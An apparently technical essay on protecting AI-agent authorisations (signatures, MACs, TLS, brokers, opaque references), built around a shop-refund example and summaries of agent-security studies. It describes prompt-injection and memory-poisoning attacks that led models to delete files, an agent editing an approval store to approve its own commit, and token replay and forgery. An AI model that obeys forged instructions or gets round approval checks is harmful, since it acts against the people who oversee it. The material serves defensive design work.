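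### The objection that signing is a ritual

Some signatures add little because only the program that made them checks them. A sceptic may suspect that developers sign such records because signing looks secure. One way to test this is to identify what verifies each signature and whether that verifier runs outside the signer's process.

| Signature | Who verifies it | Is the verifier outside the signer's process? |
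|---|---|---|
| ZeroGate's pass | The gate in the client that sends the request | Yes; a separate review service signs the pass |
| AgentCap's token | The gateway in front of the tools | Unclear; the paper calls the gateway separate but doesn't specify its process |
| Envelopes in *Beyond OAuth* | Another web service, such as a second bank | Yes |
| Open Agent Passport: the passport | The policy checker | It depends on whether the registry runs separately from the checker |
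| Open Agent Passport: the log entry | An auditor, after the action | Yes, but too late to prevent the action |

The objection is weakest against the envelopes. Citi and Chase share no memory, and a MAC would require them to share a secret key, which would let Chase forge Citi balances. In AgentCap, the need for a signature depends on the installation. A developer who runs the policy engine and the gateway in one process could replace the signed token with a table entry and lose very little. The signature would matter if the gateway later moved to another machine.

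The same test can also show where a signature is missing. After ZeroGate's gate accepts a pass, it writes a receipt, which the client sends to a separate service that performs the upload. The upload service checks that the receipt matches the pass and the action, but it can't confirm that the gate wrote the receipt, because the receipt is unsigned. Wang acknowledges that a malicious client with the right access credential could forge one. The design therefore works only with a client that its operator trusts, and Wang suggests a signed statement from the gate as one possible remedy.

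The sceptic is partly right about the Open Agent Passport's log entries, because their signatures don't help the executor decide whether to pay. But the signatures do make the log harder to rewrite. In the hosted version, APort holds the private key, so a shop that regretted a refund couldn't alter the signed entry without an auditor noticing, although APort itself could sign a false one. In the local version, the shop could change the entry and recompute the hash.

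## The case for protecting the connection or looking the decision up

A signature on the refund record lets the executor verify where the record came from. The record can stay unsigned if the gate sends it over a connection that identifies the gate, or if the executor can query the gate for its decision. A third design sends no record, because a single component makes the decision, holds the payment credential and calls the payment service.

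### An authenticated connection

Most web traffic uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts a connection and lets the client check the server's identity. The server presents a certificate, a signed statement that links its name to a public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS the client does the same, so each side can verify which service is at the other end.

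With mutual TLS, the refund takes five steps:

1. The gate opens a connection to the executor. Each presents its certificate and proves that it holds the private key.
2. The executor checks that an authority it trusts issued the gate's certificate, that the certificate names `refund-gate`, and that its own settings allow `refund-gate` to approve refunds.
3. The gate sends the plain record: refund, order 417, 80.00 EUR, customer-2291, and an identifier for this approval.
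4. The executor checks that it hasn't already used the identifier, then calls the payment service with the details in the record.
5. The executor returns the result to the gate over the same connection.

Developers can easily leave the second step incomplete. A company may issue certificates to hundreds of its own services, and if the executor accepts any of them, any of those services can approve refunds, including one that sends newsletters.

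TLS detects changes to the data on its way, so an attacker on the network can't turn 80 into 8,000. It also rejects a message that someone copies and sends again within the same connection. The executor still needs the identifier, because the gate may open a new connection and repeat the approval if the result gets lost. (TLS 1.3 has an optional feature, early data, that an attacker can replay on a new connection, so the gate shouldn't use it for approvals.)

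If the gate and the executor are separate processes on one machine, they can use a Unix-domain socket instead, and neither needs a key or a certificate. When a process connects, the kernel records its process ID and user account. The process at the other end can read these peer credentials, on Linux through the `SO_PEERCRED` option. The gate would run under its own account, and the executor would accept approvals only from that account.

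Peer credentials distinguish accounts better than they distinguish programs. If a developer starts the gate and the agent under the same account, the account doesn't show which of them is connecting. The process number is a poor substitute, because the kernel reuses numbers after processes end. And if the gate opened a connection and then passed its file descriptor to another process, the kernel would still report the gate's credentials.

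### What the connection leaves out

An authenticated connection identifies the last sender, which may not be the gate. Suppose the shop puts a message queue between the gate and the executor so that approvals can wait during busy periods. The gate has an authenticated connection to the queue, and the queue has another to the executor. The executor can verify only that the record came from the queue. It has to trust the queue to accept refund approvals only from the gate and to deliver them unchanged.

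A proxy that decrypts incoming TLS traffic and opens a new connection has the same effect. It can add a line naming `refund-gate` as the sender, but the executor then relies on the proxy to name the sender correctly.

Knowing who sent a request also doesn't establish what the sender may do. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a request from a known agent may still lack authority from the person the agent claims to serve. If the shop's agent connected directly to the executor, its certificate would still be valid after a customer hijacked the model.

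Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reach a similar conclusion about tokens. They compare existing standards against eight requirements for systems in which agents delegate work to other agents. They judge that OAuth's mutual-TLS standard meets only one of the eight, by tying a token to its holder so that a thief can't use it elsewhere. The standard doesn't narrow an agent's authority when the agent delegates a task, or provide a way to withdraw that authority.

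The connection also leaves no proof of what was sent once it closes. In TLS, the two sides use signatures to identify themselves at the start, but they protect the data that follows with secret keys they share. The executor could therefore have produced any message it claims to have received, just as it could have produced a MAC. If its log shows an approval for 8,000 euros and the gate's log shows 80, an auditor can't settle the dispute from a recording of the connection. This matters less if one company runs both components and trusts its own logs.

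### An opaque reference

Another option is to keep the record at the gate and send only an identifier:

1. The gate approves the refund and stores the record under a long random identifier, such as `7Qm2xV9dTt4RkZ0bLw8sHg`.
2. The gate gives the identifier to the agent, which passes it to the executor.
3. The executor sends the identifier to the gate over TLS, along with a credential showing that it is the refund executor.
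4. The gate finds the record. It checks that the approval names this executor and that it hasn't expired, nobody has withdrawn it and no executor has used it. The gate then marks the approval as used and returns the details.
5. The executor calls the payment service with the details from the reply.

The identifier can safely pass through the model because a changed identifier almost certainly matches no record, and the amount and payee come from the gate's reply. Someone who steals the identifier and can reach the executor can trigger the 80-euro refund that the gate approved, but no other.

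OAuth has a standard for this kind of lookup. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, describes how a server that receives an access token can ask the issuer whether the token is still active and what it permits. The standard covers OAuth's own tokens, but the shop could copy the pattern. The gate's reply might look like this:

```
{"active":true,"aud":"refund-executor","exp":1791381900,
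 "action":"refund","order":417,"amount":"80.00",
 "currency":"EUR","payee":"customer-2291"}
```

The standard defines the first three fields. `aud` names the intended recipient, and `exp` gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. Services can add their own fields, as the shop does for the refund details.

If the token has expired, never existed or belongs to a different recipient, the reply is only `{"active":false}`. Richer advises issuers not to give the reason, because that would reveal information about their records. Issuers must also authenticate whoever asks. Otherwise, an attacker could submit guesses until the issuer confirmed a valid token.

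Richer's protocol reports a token's state but has no step that marks the token as used, so the shop has to add one. If the gate only reported the state, two copies of the executor could query it at the same moment, both receive `true` and each pay 80 euros. The gate therefore has to look up the approval and mark it as used in a single database operation.

That creates a smaller problem, because the reply may get lost after the gate has marked the approval. The gate can safely repeat the reply to the same executor if the executor sends the approval's identifier with each payment request and the payment service rejects any second payment with the same identifier.

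### What a lookup gains and costs

The main benefit is that a withdrawal takes effect at the next lookup. When the fraud team cancels the refund at 14:01, the gate updates its stored record, and an executor that checks at 14:03 gets `false`. With a signed object, the executor would accept the approval until 14:05 unless it had another way to detect the cancellation. The lookup still has to come immediately before the payment.

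The gate also needs no signing key for its approvals, although TLS still needs keys. The identifier is 22 characters long, compared with roughly 300 for the signed refund record and its signature. The identifier contains nothing about the order or the customer, so a copy in a log reveals neither. A working identifier in a log is still a risk, and Richer lets issuers require the token to be sent in the body of a request, because servers often log web addresses.

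In return, each refund needs an extra exchange of messages, and the gate has to be running when the executor acts. If the gate doesn't answer, the executor must refuse to pay, because otherwise an attacker could disable the gate and submit refunds that nobody had approved. An outage at the gate therefore stops every refund, including those it approved earlier. In Wang's example, a team approves a report in advance and releases it later. The release would fail in the same way if the approval service went offline before it.

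A server can make fewer lookups by reusing an earlier reply, but that reply may be out of date. Richer warns that a withdrawn token keeps working while a server relies on its stored reply. The standard forbids reuse after the expiry time and suggests that highly sensitive systems avoid reuse altogether. Reuse would not help the shop, since the executor looks up each refund only once.

In some systems, the gate writes approvals to a shared database, and the executor reads them there instead of asking the gate. The executor can then work while the gate is down, as long as the database is up. But anyone who can add a row can approve a refund, so only the gate's account should have that permission. Also, if an administrator restores last night's backup, an approval that an executor used this morning may appear unused again.

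### Authenticating the reply

An attacker who can forge the gate's reply can make up an identifier instead of stealing one, send it to the executor and answer the lookup with `{"active":true}` and a refund of 8,000 euros. Richer therefore requires TLS for the lookup, and the executor must check the server's certificate. Developers sometimes turn this check off to get a test system working. If they forget to turn it back on, anyone who can intercept the connection can approve refunds.

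The lookup therefore relies on an authenticated connection, and here too the executor can't later prove to an outsider what the gate replied. Lodderstedt and Dzhuvinov's later standard, *JSON Web Token (JWT) Response for OAuth Token Introspection*, deals with this by having the issuer sign the reply. They intend it for cases where the recipient needs stronger assurance about who issued the reply, or where the issuer accepts liability for its contents. Their example is a server that uses verified personal data to create certificates for legally recognised electronic signatures.

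The signed reply identifies its issuer, the server that requested it and when it was issued. It also has a type label, so a server that checks the label won't mistake the reply for an access token. For the refund, a signed reply would provide both an up-to-date answer and lasting evidence of the approval. But the gate would need a signing key again, and would still have to be running.

Lodderstedt and Dzhuvinov also warn that every lookup tells the issuer when someone is using a service. This makes little difference while the shop runs both the gate and the executor. If an outside company ran the gate, it would learn when each refund took place, so the shop might prefer to put the details in the object itself.

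### A broker that makes the call

A broker combines the gate and the executor in one program and keeps the agent outside it:

1. The agent sends the proposed refund to the broker.
2. The broker applies the shop's rules, using the order database.
3. The broker records its approval and calls the payment service with a credential that only the broker holds.
4. The broker stores the result and tells the agent that the customer has received the refund.

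No authorisation object leaves the broker, so an attacker has nothing to forge or alter in transit. The approval is an unsigned record inside one trusted process, so the conditions for leaving a record unsigned also apply, including that no other component can have the payment credential.

The broker also concentrates risk. An attacker who takes it over gains every credential it holds, and if the broker goes down, every action that depends on those credentials stops. It can still approve bad refunds, because a hijacked agent can request any refund the rules allow.

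### Handles for credentials that an agent acquires

The payment credential exists before the agent starts work. Agents may also obtain credentials during a task, by opening accounts or renting computers. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a broker for this situation.

Suppose the shop's agent signs up with a parcel-tracking company, which issues an access key. The shop expects a key that can read delivery updates, but this one can also cancel shipments. The order and the receipt might look the same in both cases, so checking the purchase wouldn't reveal the difference. In Zhu and Wang's design, the broker would handle the key as follows:

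1. It receives the key and puts it in a vault that the agent can't read.
2. It asks the tracking company what the key permits. If the broker can't establish this or a safe upper limit, the key stays in the vault.
3. It compares the answer with the limits for the task, taking into account what the agent already has. For example, a policy may let an agent read sensitive data or publish to the outside world, but not both.
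4. If the key is within the limits, the broker gives the agent an opaque handle.
5. To use the key, the agent sends the handle and a request. The broker checks the request against the current limits and makes the call with the real key.

The handle works like an opaque reference, except that the agent presents it to the broker that issued it. The secret key never reaches the agent. If a provider's system can't keep the secret away from the agent, Zhu and Wang require a gateway in front of the resource. If that isn't possible either, their design doesn't support the provider.

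The design still uses signatures internally. An issuer signs the permission to acquire the resource, a monitor signs the decision to activate it, and the broker signs a permit for each use. Each permit specifies the exact request, expires, and works only once. The broker also records the permits in a ledger and rejects any it can't find there. As with AgentCap's token, the signatures matter mainly if the issuer, the monitor and the broker run separately.

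Zhu and Wang require the broker to recheck the permit, mark it as used and carry out the action in a single transaction, which either completes as a whole or changes nothing. They say that checking in one process and then calling an unconnected executor doesn't satisfy the design. This is difficult for the shop, because its database and the payment company's systems can't share a transaction. Their alternative is for the recipient to redeem the permit before acting. The payment service would then have to verify an authorisation object, but the broker was supposed to make that verification unnecessary.

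In tests with harmless stand-ins for real resources, Zhu and Wang's implementation accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The unsafe sequences included a credential more powerful than the one the agent had ordered, and a request whose target changed after the broker had prepared the permit. They also connected the broker to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both legitimate cases completed, and 16 unsafe ones, including a missing permit and a second use of the same authorisation, produced no unauthorised request to start a container.

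The researchers chose these cases in advance, and no model selected the tools. The tests show that the code enforces its rules in those cases, but not how well it would resist an attacker who searches for new ones. The design's guarantees also don't cover shell commands or direct access to the network or Docker, so whoever installs the broker has to block those routes separately.

### A broker whose agents carry tokens

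Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that also checks every tool call, but their agents do carry authorisation objects. Dantuluri and Sundi don't say whether the broker holds the tools' credentials. If the shop's main agent gave the refund to a second agent, the broker would issue a new token that permitted only this refund and named the second agent's workload identity, a cryptographic identity for a running program. When the second agent called the refund tool, the broker would check the token's MAC and limits, whether anyone had revoked the token, and whether the agent presenting it was the one named in it.

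A MAC suits this design because the broker both issues and verifies the tokens, so it doesn't have to share the secret key with anyone.

The paper compares the broker with a simple system that its authors built to represent common practice. In that system, agents pass on one broad credential and the model decides which actions to allow. The tests assumed that an attacker controlled the model's output completely. All four attacks succeeded against the simple system:

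- misusing an agent's legitimate authority
- replaying a stolen token
- gaining permissions that the task didn't require
- exploiting a compromised sub-agent with too much authority

The broker blocked all four. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a limit from a token or using a token after the broker had revoked the token it was derived from. It rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. A sound MAC should reject such tokens almost every time, so this result mainly suggests that the checking code has no obvious bug.

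Dantuluri and Sundi then measured how much a compromised sub-agent could do in 2,000 simulated delegations, in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A sub-agent with the broad credential could perform all 8,100, while one using the broker could perform only the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5. This difference depends on the environment and would be smaller with broader tasks or fewer tools. More generally, adding tools to the system doesn't give a compromised agent more power if its token covers only its task.

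A further attack, which used a stolen token together with the victim's workload identity, succeeded, as the researchers expected. The broker therefore depends on an authenticated connection to tell agents apart. Malicious code inside an agent could probably use both the agent's token and its identity, although the token's limits would still apply.

Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the code they tested. They also haven't tested the broker with a live model or connected it to existing agent frameworks, so the results support the logic of the design more than its performance in a real deployment.

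### The alternatives compared with a signed object

| Design | What it assumes | What it survives | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated connection | The gate connects directly to the executor, which checks the gate's identity and its right to approve refunds | An attacker who reads or changes network traffic | An untrusted queue or proxy in between; theft of the gate's TLS key or misuse of its account; a later dispute that needs proof |
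| Opaque reference | The executor can reach the gate or a trusted store and authenticate the reply | Alteration of the identifier on the way; withdrawal before the lookup | A gate outage, which stops refunds; reuse of an old reply; an attacker who can forge replies or write to the store |
| Broker that makes the call | Only the broker has the credential, and no other route leads to the tool | A hijacked agent, within the limits of the broker's rules | A second copy of the credential; takeover of the broker; rules that allow too much |
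| Signed object | The executor has the right public key and performs every check | Untrusted carriers; long delays before use; a gate outage after signing | Theft of the private key; a withdrawal that the executor doesn't learn about; a missing check on reuse |

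## What changes when execution moves to another process or service

The protection the refund record needs depends first on who can write to it between the gate's decision and the payment. A shop may start with the gate and the executor in one process and later move the executor out of it, perhaps to keep the payment credential away from the agent or to let several agents share one executor. Each such move lets more programs write a record that the executor might accept.

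| Where the executor runs | Who else can write a record that reaches it | Least protection that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| In the gate's process | Nobody, if the process meets the conditions for unsigned objects | None |
| In another process under the same user account | Every program under that account, including scripts that the agent runs | A separate account or sandbox for untrusted code, after which the executor can check peer credentials |
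| In a proxy that listens on a network port of the same machine | Programs under any account on the machine | A Unix-domain socket that only the gate's account can open, or a MAC with a key that other accounts can't read |
| In another service in the same organisation | Other services and machines on the internal network | Mutual TLS directly from the gate, with a check of the gate's name |
| In a service that receives the record through an intermediary | The intermediary and anyone who can write to it | A MAC or signature that the intermediary can't create, or an opaque reference that the executor looks up |

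The last column covers only invention and alteration. The executor still has to deal with expiry, reuse and withdrawal in every case.

### Amoeba and the check field

Designers of operating systems faced the same change in the 1980s. A kernel's tables protect capabilities without cryptography, but they cover only one machine.

*Using Sparse Capabilities in a Distributed Operating System* (Tanenbaum, Mullender and van Renesse, 1986) describes a different arrangement for Amoeba, an operating system that ran across many networked computers. Amoeba's programs kept capabilities in their own memory and sent them to one another in messages, so a program could write any bits into a capability. The designers also didn't want to depend on every machine's kernel. When they explain how Amoeba protects its servers' addresses, they note that the users of a personal computer may be able to tamper with its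 kernel.

An Amoeba capability had four fields:

- the address of the server that managed the object (48 bits)
- the object's number on that server (24 bits)
- the rights, with one bit for each permitted operation (8 bits)
- a random-looking number that made the capability hard to forge (48 bits)

Coulouris, Dollimore and Kindberg (1994), in *Distributed Systems*, call the last of these the check field. The 1986 paper gives several ways to compute it. In one, the server chooses a secret random number when it creates an object, stores the number in its own table and calculates:

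```
check field = F( random number XOR rights )
```

XOR combines two strings of bits, and F is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. When a program presents the capability, the server looks up the random number and repeats the calculation with the rights listed in the capability. If the program has changed "read" to "read and write", the result doesn't match the check field and the server refuses the request. The check field works much like a MAC that only its issuer can verify.

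Coulouris and colleagues estimate that a program would need about 6,300 years to try every possible check field, at 2 milliseconds per guess. This assumes the program has to send each guess to the server. But with the formula above, a program that knew F and held a read-only capability could test random numbers on its own computer. At a billion tests a second, it would try all the 48-bit numbers in a little over three days. A modern MAC with a key of 128 bits or more rules out this kind of search.

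The check field also didn't prevent copying, since an Amoeba capability was a bearer token. Tanenbaum and colleagues dealt with theft separately, in one method by encrypting capabilities with a key specific to the sending and receiving machines. If a third machine recorded a message and resent it, the different source address would cause the server to decrypt the capability with the wrong key and get nonsense. The method depended on the network hardware supplying a source address that attackers couldn't fake.

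Similarly, once the executor runs on another machine, the shop's gate has to send it ordinary data. A check value or the connection itself must protect that data.

### Boundaries on one machine

A trust boundary can appear before the record leaves the machine. Suppose the shop moves the executor into a separate process and runs both processes under the account `shop`. The executor listens on a Unix-domain socket that only this account can open. If the agent's tool for running scripts also runs under it, a script can open the socket and send a record for 8,000 euros.

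*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a system that signs requests even on a single machine. The system places each coding agent in a "cell", a sandbox that can reach files, programs and the network only through a local broker. Each cell has its own Ed25519 key and signs every request, together with the time and a nonce. Commey explains that any process of the same user can connect to the broker's socket, so the broker needs the signature to stop one cell from acting as another.

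These signatures identify the cell making a request but don't carry any approval. If the request needs a person's approval, the broker keeps the decision in its own store and gives the cell only an opaque reference, which the cell presents when it repeats the request. The sandbox prevents the cell from writing to the store.

Commey tested the system with 74 scripted attacks and then removed one defence at a time. Without authentication, three more attacks succeeded: impersonating another cell, connecting with a key that the operator hadn't registered, and altering a request. Without the checks on time and nonces, an attacker could replay a request immediately or after the broker restarted.

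Removing the sandbox around the agent did more damage. All ten attacks that bypassed the broker then succeeded, even though the broker still checked signatures. In one, the agent edited the approval store to approve its own commit, a saved change to the code. None of the ten succeeded with the sandbox in place. But Commey treats the sandbox as trusted and didn't test whether an agent could escape from it.

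Signing the refund record would not be enough for the shop yet, because a script that runs as `shop` can usually read any key file that the gate can read, and perhaps the payment credential as well. The shop first has to move the agent's scripts to another account or into a sandbox. The executor can then use the kernel's peer credentials to recognise the gate, and the record can stay unsigned. Keys become useful when several sandboxed programs share one account, as Commey's cells do, because the account no longer distinguishes them.

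The shop might next turn the executor into a proxy, which adds the payment credential to approved requests and forwards them to the payment service. Many proxies listen on a network port, even when they serve only programs on the same machine. By default, a program under any account can connect to that port. The kernel reports the caller's account for a Unix-domain socket but not for a network port, so the shop can choose a Unix-domain socket instead. If the proxy supports only network ports, the gate can add a MAC to each record, using a key that only the gate and the proxy can read.

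### Headers that a service trusts

Web services often pass a decision along in an HTTP header, a line sent with a request. The shop could put its gate in a proxy that checks each refund and adds `X-Refund-Approved: yes` before forwarding it to the executor. But anyone can write that line, and a forged copy works if the proxy forwards headers from outside unchanged or if an outsider can reach the executor directly.

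The web application framework Next.js had a critical flaw, CVE-2025-29927, that arose from trust in a header (Next.js, 2025). Developers often use Next.js middleware, code that runs before a request reaches a page, to check whether a user may see the page. The framework used an internal header to keep its own requests from triggering the middleware in an endless loop. Coopersmith (2025), in *CVE-2025-29927*, passed on the developers' announcement that a request could skip the middleware and any authorisation check in it. According to Akamai's *Detecting and Mitigating an Authorization Bypass Vulnerability in Next.js*, the framework didn't properly validate the header, which only its own internal requests should have carried.

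The Next.js developers received the report on 27 February 2025. They released fixes for the two newest versions on 17 and 18 March, published the advisory on 21 March and fixed two older versions over the next two days. They advised anyone who couldn't update to block outside requests that contained the header.

The flaw mattered only for applications that relied on the middleware and didn't check authorisation again later. In the shop, the executor would do that later check. If it requires an approval object that it can authenticate, a request that skips the gate fails. Without that requirement, the executor would treat the request as having passed through the gate and pay it.

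Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes such an executor, which runs an action only if it receives from the gate a signed object matching the action's hash. In tests on one computer, Fatmi reports that none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded without this object. But the paper also reports coverage of 0.9987 during the bypass tests and 0.9993 without them. By the paper's definition, coverage below 1 means that some actions ran without a valid object, which is hard to reconcile with zero successful bypasses. Fatmi attributes the gaps to deliberate test probes, injected faults and malformed requests.

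Google Cloud's Identity-Aware Proxy (IAP) checks a user's identity and permissions before it forwards a request to an application. *Securing your app with signed headers* explains that IAP adds a signed JWT and plain headers containing the user's identity. IAP removes any such headers that arrive from outside, so an attacker can't forge them by sending a request through the proxy. An attacker who bypasses the proxy can forge the plain headers, but not the JWT.

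Google cites three risks to explain the signed header: someone may accidentally disable IAP, misconfigure a firewall, or gain unauthorised access from within the project. In each case, a request can reach the application without passing through IAP. The signature therefore protects against network configuration mistakes as well as outsiders.

Google tells developers to check the JWT's signature, algorithm, key, issuer, expiry time and audience. They also have to exempt Google's health checks, automated requests that test whether a server is running, because these don't carry the JWT. Google advises using a path that isn't sensitive for health checks. If the shop made the same exemption, it would have to ensure that a request to the exempt path couldn't trigger a refund.

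The JWT identifies the user and may list the access conditions the request met, but it doesn't describe an action. The executor could use such a header to confirm which employee sent a refund request. It would still need separate proof that the gate had approved a refund of 80 euros on order 417.

### Internal services and intermediaries

If the shop moves the executor to another of its own servers, other services on the same network could send it a record, even if a firewall keeps customers out. Mutual TLS is enough if the gate connects directly to the executor and the executor checks that the certificate is the gate's.

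If the record travels through a queue, the queue's administrator, its software or any service that can add messages could have written what the executor receives, even if the same company runs them all. For a small system, it may be reasonable for the shop to restrict who can add messages and trust the queue's software and administrators. Otherwise, the gate has to protect the record before it enters the queue, or send an opaque reference that the executor looks up at the gate.

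A MAC is enough if the gate and the executor share a key that the queue doesn't have. If the shop stored the key in a configuration file that all its services could read, the MAC would protect against little more than accidental changes. When the agent carries the record from the gate to the executor, it is an intermediary like the queue, so it must not have the key either.

### Approvals in saved state

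An approval also leaves the process when the program saves it to a file or a database, even if the same program reads it back later. Others might then be able to create or change the refund approval, such as another service that uses the same database, an administrator, or an attacker who exploits a flaw in the shop's website to send the database their own commands.

Agent frameworks make this kind of storage easy. OpenAI's *Human in the loop*, a guide to its Agents SDK, includes an example that asks for approval in the terminal and temporarily stores the run's state in a file. OpenAI's *Results and state* describes the saved snapshot that an application passes back to the framework after someone has approved or rejected the pending calls. *Tool Approval & State Persistence* describes a similar feature in the SDK of OpenRouter, a company that offers access to many models. The feature stores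 approval decisions along with messages and tool results, so they persist between runs.

These features let a program continue where it stopped, but they don't necessarily authenticate the saved state. A developer can test this by pausing a run with an 80-euro refund pending, changing the amount in the saved copy to 90 and resuming. The developer can then repeat the test with a rejected refund, changing the rejection to an approval. If the program continues in either case, the shop has to add its own protection for the saved state.

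The Agents SDK's fingerprint of a call's arguments may not reveal tampering with the saved copy. An attacker who can edit both the arguments and the fingerprint there can make them match, unless the fingerprint depends on a secret key.

If the shop can't stop accounts other than the gate's from writing to the database, the gate can add a MAC before saving an approval and verify it after loading. The key has to stay outside the database. The MAC should cover the decision, the full action and the run's identifier. Without the identifier, an attacker could copy a genuine approval from one run into another.

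A MAC doesn't show whether a record is missing or out of date. Someone could delete the row that records the fraud team's withdrawal, or replace a used approval with a copy from before its use, and every MAC left in the store would still verify. An old copy can also replace a newer record without an attacker. In Commey's system, both the broker and the reviewer's tool update the approval store, so a reviewer's tool working from an old copy could have restored an approval that the broker had already marked as used. Commey prevented this with a lock that lets only one program at a time read, change and save the store.

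### Approvals in the model's context

The context is the text a language model reads before it responds. It contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages, stored memories and the results of tool calls. Outsiders can write to several of these. If the shop's agent finds "the manager approved a refund of 8,000 euros" in its memory, the text alone doesn't show whether a manager or a customer put it there.

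Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested what happens when the model has to decide which instruction to follow. In one experiment, an agent that managed files had a memory record with an instruction to preserve them. A second, forged record claimed high authority and contained an instruction to delete everything. The developer told the agent to consult its memory and didn't forbid deletion. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each called the deletion tool in every trial.

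That result came from one carefully worded attack, and other wordings were much less successful. Across 50 prompts and 29 models, the average rate of deletion calls was between 1.21% and 20.2%, depending on which calls Leong counted. The forged authority may not have been essential. In a separate test, all ten models also obeyed a casual request that gave a reason for the deletion but claimed no authority. Some models seem to act on what they find in memory whether or not it looks official.

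Leong corrected the paper in October 2026. The original claimed that models often recognised forged authority and obeyed it anyway, but its keyword test for recognition mostly matched phrases that meant the opposite. The correction also limits the claims about external checks to what the tests covered.

Each genuine memory record carries a MAC, which Leong calls a signature for short. The external check is a separate program that verifies the MAC before the model sees the record. It rejected the record in all 750 trials, each of which used a record with one of five faults: a MAC made with the wrong key, altered content, an expired time, a reused nonce or no MAC.

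Leong warns that these rejections are "deterministic by construction". A correct program rejects a mismatched MAC every time, so repeating the test adds little evidence. The result shows that the code handled these five faults as its author intended, but not how often a determined attacker would find another way in. A separate round of tests found a bug. The program accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future because it calculated a negative age and treated the record as fresh. Only someone with the key could have exploited this.

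A further 600 trials tested what happened after a record had passed the check. In some, a legitimate tool had added a valid MAC to text that an attacker controlled, so the record was authentic but contained the attacker's instruction. A second program, also outside the model, allowed deletions only with a token that named a folder. It blocked all 123 attempts to delete files without a token and, when there was a token, all 83 attempts to delete something outside the named folder. But when the attacker's text named files inside the folder, the agent deleted them in 31 of 42 trials. The count rose to 36 when Leong repeated the test with a higher length limit for the models' responses, because the original limit had cut off some of Claude's.

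The shop would have the same problem if it gave the agent a token for any refund up to 100 euros. A customer could hide a request for an 80-euro refund in a message, and the token would cover it. The executor would reject a refund of 8,000 euros, but it couldn't tell an 80-euro refund the shop wanted from one the customer had talked the agent into.

Protecting memory also leaves other routes into the context open. Leong notes that an attacker can put the same false claim in a tool's output, which the check on memory records does not cover. The shop could try to authenticate every source of text, but the customer's own messages still have to reach the model. It is safer to pass the approval through the context only as a signed object or an opaque reference, and to have the executor ignore anything else in the model's output about who approved what.

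## Who else can issue a valid authorisation, and whom it must convince

When a refund approval travels through a queue or the model's context, the gate can protect it with a MAC or a digital signature. Both let the recipient detect a changed amount, but with a MAC, any component that can check an approval can also issue a valid one.

### Two components that share a key

Suppose the gate and the executor are the only components with the MAC key. The executor could forge an approval for 8,000 euros, but it would gain nothing, because it already holds the payment credential and could pay the money without an approval. As long as nobody else relies on these approvals, a MAC protects the payment from outsiders about as well as a signature would.

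A signature helps settle disputes and also limits the damage if the executor's settings leak. An attacker who finds the MAC key in an old backup of those settings can forge approvals, but the gate's public key can't be used to forge them.

### Each added verifier can also issue

The shop might later add a dashboard that shows managers which refunds had genuine approvals. To check a MAC, the dashboard needs the key. It has no payment credential and no authority to approve anything, but with the key it can write an approval for 8,000 euros that the executor will accept. An attacker can now steal the key from the gate, the executor or the dashboard, and the dashboard is probably the least protected. If a gate shares one MAC key with *v* verifiers, *v* + 1 components can issue approvals. With a signature, only the gate can issue them, however many verifiers the shop adds.

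The gate can avoid this by sharing a different key with each verifier. The dashboard could then forge only approvals addressed to itself. However, the gate has to know in advance who will check each approval and attach a separate tag for each verifier. This is manageable for one gate and a few verifiers. If *n* components all send approvals to one another, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, which is 45 for ten components and 4,950 for a hundred. With signatures, each component needs only one key pair.

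Another solution is to let only the issuer check the MAC, as Dantuluri and Sundi's broker does. Everyone else then has to ask the gate, as with an opaque reference.

### A reimbursement that passes through four parties

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested a design that combines a shared MAC key with signatures. The researchers, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), built an invented medical reimbursement system on Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets independently developed agents exchange messages and tasks. Each claim involves four parties:

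1. A reimbursement client starts the request.
2. A patient agent writes the authorisation, which sets the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the insurance coverage, the treatment and the permitted action.
3. A hospital agent validates the claim and forwards it.
4. An insurance agent makes the decision.

The insurance agent receives its request from the hospital agent, but the authority for the claim came from the patient agent. The insurance agent therefore has to check both who sent the request and what the patient agent authorised. The prototype uses separate data for each check.

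The authorisation evidence contains a hash of the authorisation's details, the path through the agents, a validity period and a nonce. A MAC protects it, and every component that creates or checks evidence has the same key. Each agent also uses its own Ed25519 key to sign every request it sends. The signature covers the sender, the receiver, the time, a nonce, and hashes of the text and the attached evidence. If any required check fails, the receiving agent neither acts on nor forwards the request.

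The researchers tried 15 attacks, and the prototype rejected 14:

| Attack | Number tried | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a detail of the authorisation, such as the amount | 5 | The hash in the MAC-protected evidence |
| Changing the request's text, the information about its sender or the attached evidence | 3 | The hashes in the signed request |
| Impersonating the sender | 1 | The Ed25519 signature |
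| Adding an unexpected agent or changing the destination | 2 | The check of the path |
| Replaying a request or the authorisation evidence | 2 | Separate records of used nonces |
| Using expired evidence | 1 | The period of validity |
| Widening the permission that one agent passes to the next | 1 | Nothing; the path check accepted it |

Donno and colleagues repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the prototype rejected every attempt. They caution that these repetitions show consistent behaviour against the same inputs, not how often the design would stop other attacks. The records of used nonces disappear when an agent restarts, and they didn't test duplicates that arrive at the same moment.

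### Raising the limit from 120 to 9,000 euros

In a separate experiment, the hospital agent was dishonest. It had its own signing key and the shared MAC key, both of which it needed for its normal work. The patient agent had authorised up to 120 euros. The hospital agent then did the following:

1. It changed the maximum to 9,000 euros.
2. It recomputed the hash of the authorisation's details.
3. It added its usual entry to the path and recomputed the MAC with the shared key.
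4. It signed a new request with its own Ed25519 key.

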